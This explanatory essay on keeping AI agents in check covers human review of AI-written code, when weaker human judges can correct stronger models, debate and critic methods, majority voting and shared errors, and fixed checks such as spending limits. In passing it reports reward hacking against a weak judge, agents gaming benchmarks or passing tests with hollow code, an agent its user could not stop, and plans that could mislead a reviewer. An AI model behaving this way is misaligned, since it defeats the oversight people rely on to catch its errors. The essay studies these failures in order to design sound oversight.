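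The company's active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, which they cautiously estimate raised output per developer about 1.5 times. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

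The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had time to read a limited amount of code closely, and the additional code got a quick approval, an automated review or both. If the invoice agent doubled the number of payments that needed approval, the clerk would probably still read about as many closely as before.

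Yet the company's basic measures of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly as a share of the total. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Possible explanations are that the automated reviewers caught the errors people no longer looked for, that developers used AI for safer changes, or that human review had caught fewer serious errors than the company assumed. He and colleagues treat their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts and early bug fixes miss many defects, outages and programs that slowly become harder to maintain. Merge rate is a particularly weak measure, since it can stay high because reviewers have become less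 strict.

The reviewers also gave AI-written code some scrutiny. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

Studies of other projects disagree about how much people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that a human and an AI wrote together closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Projects that did skip reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that the projects considered the risk. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*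 (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than humans' did, although people merged the agents' pull requests faster.

The choice of sample and method explains some of this disagreement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those that did was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. But among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% if the analysis includes only repositories that stayed active throughout.

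A review or a comment shows only that someone looked at the code, not whether they would have caught an error. A company could test this by occasionally planting a harmless mistake, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

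## Who can correct the model when it is better than its checkers?

Planted mistakes can show whether people are paying attention, but correcting an error takes more than attention. To stop the payment against order 7731, the clerk has to notice that something is wrong, know the right order or recognise it when she sees it, and have the power to change the payment. Lemkin lacked the power to stop the Replit agent. The other two requirements depend on skill, and a clerk who is less skilled with invoices than the model may fail both, even if she reads carefully.

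Experts can miss errors even when asked to look for them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos by planting errors in its output and asking experts to verify it. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct output.

### When the weaker judge has the final say

Suppose each invoice needs a yes-or-no decision, to pay it or hold it. The model is right 95% of the time and the clerk 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 invoices, they would on average do as follows:

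| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 | 19 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 1 |

The clerk and the model disagree on 23 invoices, and the model is right on 19 of them (83%). Always using the clerk's answer when they disagree lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, while always using the model's keeps accuracy at 95% but means her work changes nothing.

Her opinion is still informative. When she and the model agree, they are right 76 times out of 77. When they disagree, the model's risk of error rises from 5% to 17%, so the company might want to check those 23 invoices more carefully, for example by phoning the supplier. If the phone calls always gave the right answer, accuracy would reach 99%.

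More generally, let m be the model's accuracy on some kind of invoice and h the clerk's. If their errors are independent, the share of disagreements in which the clerk is right is

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

This is above one half only when h is greater than m, so the clerk should override the model only on the kinds of invoice where she is more accurate.

### Facts that only the clerk knows

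Now suppose that one invoice in ten depends on facts only the clerk knows. Perhaps the warehouse manager told her in the corridor that half a delivery had arrived damaged. The model is right about 60% of these invoices and the clerk about 95%. For the overall averages to stay the same, the model must be right about 98.9% of the other invoices, and the clerk about 78.3%. If she overrides the model only on the invoices that depend on her own knowledge, the accuracy of the whole system is

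0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 95% = 98.5%

The weaker judge has removed 70% of the model's errors, but she has to recognise which invoices these are. If she spots only half of them, accuracy is 96.75%. If she spots them all but also decides about 19% of the others herself, she loses the entire gain.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, kept people in one of its agent systems partly for this reason. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform where agents help run recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or offers a user sees. When a training job fails, a language model reads the logs, writes a diagnosis and proposes new settings. An operator can then approve the proposal, reject it or supply other settings.

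Ao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the operator. Some of the model's diagnoses were coherent but broke business rules that the agent had no access to. Operators also sometimes based decisions on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written down. Letting the agent proceed whenever it was confident would not solve this, because an unrecorded freeze would not lower its confidence. Ao and colleagues reject that approach for a different reason, which is that the company needs a record of who approved each change to shared infrastructure.

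Ao and colleagues don't report how often an operator's knowledge prevented a mistake. The approval system had only an eight-day pilot, with 16 runs by test users. From these runs and some conversations with future operators, they got the impression that campaign managers treat the model's proposal as authoritative, while engineers treat it as a hypothesis to edit. They present this as an anecdote, but if it is true, campaign managers are less likely than engineers to override the agent, even though they are the most likely to know about the campaign.

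The operators also lacked facts that the software could find. Before one training run, the platform's checks found three problems in the source data that the operator hadn't known about, including a payment table with no data for January. The run would have finished without an error message and produced a model trained on corrupted data.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Experiments on people working with AI fit the arithmetic fairly well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

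People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance compared with the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

In over 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% and people with the AI 90%.

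A company that measured only how people performed in the hotel task would see a gain of 14 percentage points and might call the system a success. It would have to test the AI alone to discover that the people were lowering performance by four points.

Results vary a lot between the experiments behind these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. An average also can't show whether a person who makes more mistakes overall prevents a few very expensive ones, which may be why a company wants her there.

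The experiments mostly predate generative AI, but the same team repeated the analysis in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

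The second row of the 2026 analysis is based on only 171 results, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. But errors in this process are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to conclude much. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as exploratory, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding matches the override calculation, in which the clerk helps by deciding her own tenth of the invoices and leaving the rest alone.

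*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern. People decided how much stock to order with help from a language model that had received a recommendation from a conventional ordering algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, in which either the model used the algorithm without a person or a person used it without the model. The experiment covered only three versions of the problem, but it shows that a person can make the final decision without making the result worse.

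### Using different mistakes

A person can help a better model only if she is right on some of the cases it gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions that AI overseers might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and used the most common answer among three people for each question.

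These groups of three answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%.

If the people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the people would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 21.7% of the questions. The actual share was only 12.7%, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard. When Sonnet was wrong, the people were right only 36.7% of the time. If the invoice clerk were also right in only 36.7% of the cases the model gets wrong, and the clerk's overall accuracy stayed the same, the model would be right in 90% of their disagreements instead of 83%.

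Shi and colleagues then tried using AI to help the people. In the first method, Sonnet supplied three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling to 61.7% with the first method and rising to 64.5% with the second. But people's accuracy rose on the questions the model got right and fell on those it got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On detailed unsafe plans by agents, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second.

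Software that chose between the human's answer and the AI's didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence scores and human help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, picked after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The confidence scores were too poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

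The researchers kept only datasets on which a model scored below 70%, so the study leaves out the tasks that would be hardest for a human fallback. They also didn't design the comparison between helped and unhelped people as a causal test, and on two datasets the AI helpers had no web search while the models they were compared with did. Still, the result suggests a change to the clerk's screen. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict. The company could show the clerk the invoice and the order side by side, and reveal the model's decision only after she has made her own.

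### Is checking easier than doing?

Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods rely on checking an answer being easier than producing it. The clerk may need an hour to find the right order among 5,000, but only a minute to compare one proposed order with the invoice.

However, in that minute she learns only that the order is a plausible match. She may have to repeat the search to be sure that no other order fits better. If she doesn't, a similar-looking order such as 7731 could get past her.

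Mathematics provides some support for the idea. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems. Each model correctly judged a larger share of the steps than it had got right when writing the solutions. However, a model that approved every step would correctly judge exactly the share it had got right, so only the margin above that share reflects an ability to find errors.

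When the answer is a plain fact, checking it may be no easier than producing it. To confirm a supplier's order number, the clerk needs the same record she would have used to look it up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one evaluation in which a model was no better at verifying factual answers than at producing them, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them. It doesn't conclude that checking facts is never easier.

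Another problem is that often nobody can label each step of an agent's work as right or wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, says it is too early to rank scalable oversight methods for agents in real use.

### Critics and debates

A person can ask a second model to find flaws in an answer instead of judging it unaided. This critic might flag that the supplier's name on the invoice differs from the name on order 7731. The clerk could check this in seconds, even without knowing which order is right.

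*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when this works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that produced the answer.

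The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6's solutions to logic puzzles, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 15.7 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 solved only 29% of these puzzles itself, while Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

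In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A clerk who accepts a critic's objections without checking them would have the same problem, especially since critics sometimes invent flaws. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism had no measurable benefit. The conditions for success are still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

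In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The researchers hoped the honest side could expose a false claim more easily than the other side could defend it. Early experiments had mixed results. Debate often helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but perhaps only because they gave the judge useful quotations.

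*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic version, a person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

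The people's accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate clearly helped them, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

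The invoice clerk normally hears from one agent, so her situation is closer to consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary users, who typically review one model's answer. The company could pay for an opposing agent, but it would have to make sure the clerk checked the objections and didn't just side with the better writer.

Debate can also shape a model during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, decided whether each solution earned a reward. When Flash Lite judged alone, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted (reward hacking), so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic also earned rewards for persuading the judge that solutions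 were wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when the true answers determined the reward. Flash Lite could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the model became more accurate than its judge even without a critic. The critic mainly helped by keeping the model's accuracy from falling after it peaked.

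Achieving this required a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. They could see when the judge was being fooled because they had the true answers, and a company without those answers would need another way to tell.

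The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models that worked through their disagreement together helped the weakest judge 6.3% more than a debate did, but stronger judges did slightly better with the debate. The comparison used only one pair of models. Elasky and colleagues also cite research by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games. Debate did best in those games for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

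### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

The clerk might also help to train a model that is better than she is. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this with a weak model in the person's place. They trained a strong model only on the weak model's labels and measured how much of the gap between them it recovered:

recovered gap = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

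A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the true answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises their finding that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap with only a GPT-2-level teacher.

A strong student model can outperform the teacher it was trained to copy, perhaps because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and the labels mostly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student may learn the general pattern before it learns the mistakes. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. If the clerk approved every invoice from a renamed supplier, the student could learn that approving them is part of the job. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still generally do worse than students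 trained on correct answers, and that confident wrong labels can do great damage when the data change.

The highest score so far came from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

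The methods did not transfer reliably. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and programming, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. When they adapted one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On the mathematics problems, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

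The student never saw the true answers, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts and receive scores based on those answers. Like the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built, the agents relied on a score that people might be unable to provide for a model that is better than all its checkers.

### Will people keep an edge?

One reply to this problem is that no model is the most competent component at everything. A model may be better than its checkers at invoices in general but worse at invoices from suppliers that have just merged. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of research papers. One of them found the AI very good on technical matters, while the human reviewers, though less thorough, made points "that can only come from years of experience". Shi and colleagues' 12.7% measures the same kind of advantage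 more broadly.

The other reply is that this advantage is shrinking. Each improvement in the model can remove some of the cases where the clerk was better, and the clerk and the model may both fail to detect the change right away. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already stronger at decisions that can be scored, adding a person has repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

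Both replies seem right, but they apply differently to judgment and to information. A better model may overtake the clerk at interpreting a confusing invoice, but it still won't have her knowledge of a damaged delivery that nobody recorded. She loses that advantage once someone writes the fact down where the agent can read it, and companies have good reason to do so. Tencent's platform already draws on 400 warnings extracted from its staff's documentation.

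Suppose the invoice company records most of what the clerk knows, and the model's accuracy on her tenth of the invoices rises from 60% to 90%. The model is now right 98% of the time overall, and her overrides can add at most half a percentage point to overall accuracy. The share of the other invoices she can take over by mistake before doing more harm than good falls from about 19% to below 3%. If she keeps overriding the model as often as she did last year, she could easily exceed that limit, and the company would find out only if it compared her decisions with the answers that later proved correct.

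## Which checks work without a better judge?

Some checks don't require anyone to judge invoices better than the model does. The simplest is to run the model several times on the same invoice and take the most common answer.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much redundancy can help when parts of a computing machine sometimes fail. His basic method was to feed the same input into three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them gave.

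Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. Together this gives

majority error = 3η² − 2η³

If three copies of an agent process the same invoice and each independently errs 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Voting reduces errors without improving the individual copies, and the program that counts the votes doesn't need to be able to process invoices.

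However, that program has to be reliable. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, the error becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each of three copies errs 5% of the time and the vote counter errs 1% of the time, the final error rate is 1.7%. If the counter also errs 5% of the time, the final error rate is 5.7%, which is worse than using one copy. An ordinary program can compare three order numbers almost perfectly. But if the answers are free text, a model may have to decide whether two of them mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the result.

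Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic. He also warned that in a network that feeds its output back into its input, a single mistake can keep affecting later results. His remedy was to keep shuffling the connections so that errors would not stay together. Agents have a similar problem with feedback when their earlier errors stay in the working text.

### A million steps without an error

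Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to every step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of completing even the first 5,000.

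The researchers made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. Of the model's output, only the move and the resulting position went into the next prompt, so confusion could not build up in the text.

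For each move, the software collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Accuracy of a single answer | Required lead, in votes | Chance of a perfect run |
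|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% |

At 99.9% accuracy, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per move by about 1,000, so a lead of three votes can be enough for a million moves.

With that lead and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning, the system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total.

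The software also discarded suspicious answers instead of trying to repair them. It rejected any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), and any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk from underneath another and then kept repeating itself until it reached the limit.

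Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But the stricter rules reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where voting can fail. The hardest move took 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers to it, the model misread the same peg, taking disk 14 for the top disk when it was disk 2.

The right answer eventually won, but voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the model had been right 40% of the time on that move and had otherwise repeated one mistake, voting until one answer led by three would have picked the right answer 23% of the time, so one such move would probably have ruined the run.

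The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, everything the model needs fits in a short prompt, and software can easily tell whether two answers are the same. The researchers also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the accuracy per move in advance. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than find one. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide a problem, and the system multiplied six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, though multiplication has a known procedure too.

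Voting needs to be done on small steps. If the model is right 99% of the time on each move, it will get all 1,000 moves in a sequence right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole sequences would not work. The invoice company could use voting for steps such as reading a total or copying an account number. Voting would be much less useful when the order is missing from the database, because no procedure leads from the prompt to the right answer and every copy of the model may make the same guess.

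### When the copies make the same mistake

Suppose again that each copy errs on 5% of invoices, but that all the copies make the same mistake on 2% of invoices. Their errors on the other invoices are independent.

| Number of copies | Majority error if all errors are independent | Majority error if 2% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.03% |

Adding copies to the vote can bring the error rate closer to 2% but never below it, because voting removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they will tend to share any misunderstanding that comes from training.

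Using different models might help. Software engineers tested the same idea with people decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

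Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their errors had been independent. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the two comparisons give different answers. Knight and Leveson concluded that theory had overestimated the reliability gained from using several versions, but they did not conclude that the method never works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later research by Hatton, who found that several versions can be usefully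 more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

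Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and size. So if a company already uses the best model, the other models good enough to check it are also the ones most likely to repeat its mistakes. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself.

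In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options, but shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

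Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 science questions, and at least one of its results could be due to chance.

How often two models make the same mistake depends greatly on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four example pairs. Of the cases in which at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Before paying for a second model, the company should therefore run both on old invoices and count the errors they share. Comparing how different their work looks would not be enough. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*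 (2026) notes that programs can be written very differently and still fail on the same inputs.

### Checks that need little skill

A unit test runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. If the agent writes code to add up invoices, a test might enter three items of €100 and require a total of €300. Anyone can run the test, but someone had to choose the input and know the right answer. If the agent writes the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding may end up in both.

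Tests can also miss rare faults. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment contained 45 faults after passing their 200 tests. One of these, a wrong index in a list of data points, caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. A set of 200 random tests has only a 23% chance of catching a fault that rare, and a 95% chance would take about 2,300 tests. Tests aimed at difficult cases can do better, but only if someone thinks of those cases. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove mostly the faults unique to one program, which would leave the faults that voting is least able to catch.

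A formal proof checker is a program that compares each step of a mathematical proof with a fixed set of rules. This takes no skill, so a simple program can verify a far more capable model's proof, even one that took great skill to find. The same method can also check proofs that software meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the software must do.

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification, and the company may have specified the wrong thing. Suppose the agent writes a payment program and proves that it never pays the same invoice number twice. The proof could be valid even if the program never pays anyone, or if it pays a supplier twice because the supplier sent the invoice again under a new number.

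Spending limits are cruder. A limit of €5,000 per payment would block a payment of €41,800 caused by a misplaced decimal point, but not the €4,180 payment against order 7731. A daily limit of €20,000 also caps each day's loss, however badly the agent goes wrong. The daily limit has to cover all the agent's payments together, or the agent could exceed it by using several accounts.

Comparing the total payments in the company's ledger with the amount that left the bank catches other errors, such as missing, duplicated or mistyped entries. But the payment against order 7731 would pass, because €4,180 left the account and the agent recorded €4,180. The comparison also needs at least one record that the agent can't change, such as the bank statement. Otherwise, an invented entry could appear in both records.

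A simple rule would have stopped that payment. The software could refuse to pay an invoice unless the order number printed on it exists in the database, and the agent's search had already shown that this one didn't. The rule can't find the right order, and it would also stop invoices with misprinted numbers, which the clerk would have to sort out. But it would work equally well if the model became ten times better than the clerk at matching invoices.

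All these checks still depend on human judgment, because people decide what to test, prove or limit. They can decide once, without time pressure, rather than at every payment. They still have to revisit the decision later, because an agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass may produce code that does little except pass them, as some of the automated researchers wrote training data to imitate their benchmark.

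### Limiting the damage

A company can also reduce the loss from errors without detecting them. The expected loss is e × L, where e is the risk of error and L is the loss from a wrong payment. Voting and tests lower e, but lowering L helps even with errors that every copy, test and clerk would miss.

Narrowing an agent's permissions is one way to limit the loss from its mistakes. Suppose the agent can pay only the bank accounts on a list that the clerk maintains. A wrong payment then goes to a real supplier, who can deduct it from the next invoice. Suppose also that asking the clerk a question costs €5 and that she always answers correctly. If the list cuts the average loss from €500 to €50, asking her is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above 10%, instead of 1%. The agent can therefore interrupt her much less often.

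With staging, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live system only after a separate step. Replit, for example, separates development and production databases. The company can run its tests on the finished result before the real data is touched. A mistake that passes those tests will still reach the live system.

A delay gives people time to discover an error. If d is the chance that someone discovers an error while a payment is waiting, the expected loss falls to e × (1 − d) × L. A two-day delay would help if the clerk reviewed the accounts every evening. It would almost never help with a wrong match that nobody notices until a supplier sends a reminder a month later. A month's delay might allow time to catch that error, but the company would pay all its suppliers late.

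Backups and undo functions have the same weakness, since someone must notice that something needs restoring. The agent also must not be able to delete the backup. If the company restores last night's copy of a database, it loses today's correct entries along with the wrong ones, unless it has a log that lets it reverse individual changes.

A system can also stop when two copies disagree, even if nobody knows which copy is right. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separate programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs gave different results.

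If the company paid only when two runs of the model agreed, and each run had an independent 5% error rate, it would hold about 9.5% of invoices and pay at most 0.25% wrongly. If both runs made the same error on 2% of invoices, it would hold about 5.8% and pay 2.1% wrongly.

This design requires a safe way to stop. The A310 could keep flying and land using backup procedures, and most invoices can wait a day. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

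Some actions can't be undone. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the company can't make the recipient forget them. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment from an honest supplier, but probably not from a fraudster who has already emptied the account.

Restoring a database can make things worse. The restored copy may no longer show that the agent paid an invoice this morning, although the money has gone. The rule against paying the same invoice number twice would then not stop the agent from paying it again.

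Actions that the company can't reverse have to be protected against before they happen. The agent can draft emails and prepare payments, and the software holds them until they pass a fixed check or someone releases them. This brings back the problems of human approval, but only for these actions.

### A reviewer inside the agent

Another copy of the model could do some of this reviewing. In a proposal called internal independent review, the agent's software sends each plan to a fresh copy of the language model before carrying it out. The copy receives the plan and the goals but not the rest of the working text. The software prompts it with scripted questions about how likely the plan is to succeed, how it could fail and what the worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate the probability of those failures, and the software averages their estimates. If the risk is too high, the agent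 must revise the plan or ask a person.

There are good reasons to use a fresh copy. It doesn't have the agent's earlier errors in its working text, and it may avoid the blind spot that Tsui found in models continuing their own output. The review could also improve the agent's ordinary work by catching plans that are harmless but would fail. In Anthropic's test, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

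But the fresh copy has the same weights as the agent. Suppose the agent errs on 5% of invoices, including 2% on which the reviewer would make the same mistake. Even if the reviewer catches 80% of the other errors, 2.6% of invoices will still be wrong. Another developer's model might share fewer of the agent's errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the company shouldn't count on this, especially with the most accurate models.

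The plan could also mislead the reviewer, for example if it includes a false claim that someone has already verified the order. Developers would have an incentive to weaken a reviewer that rejected too many good plans. Internal review is therefore better used as one safeguard among several than as a reason to let the agent run unsupervised.

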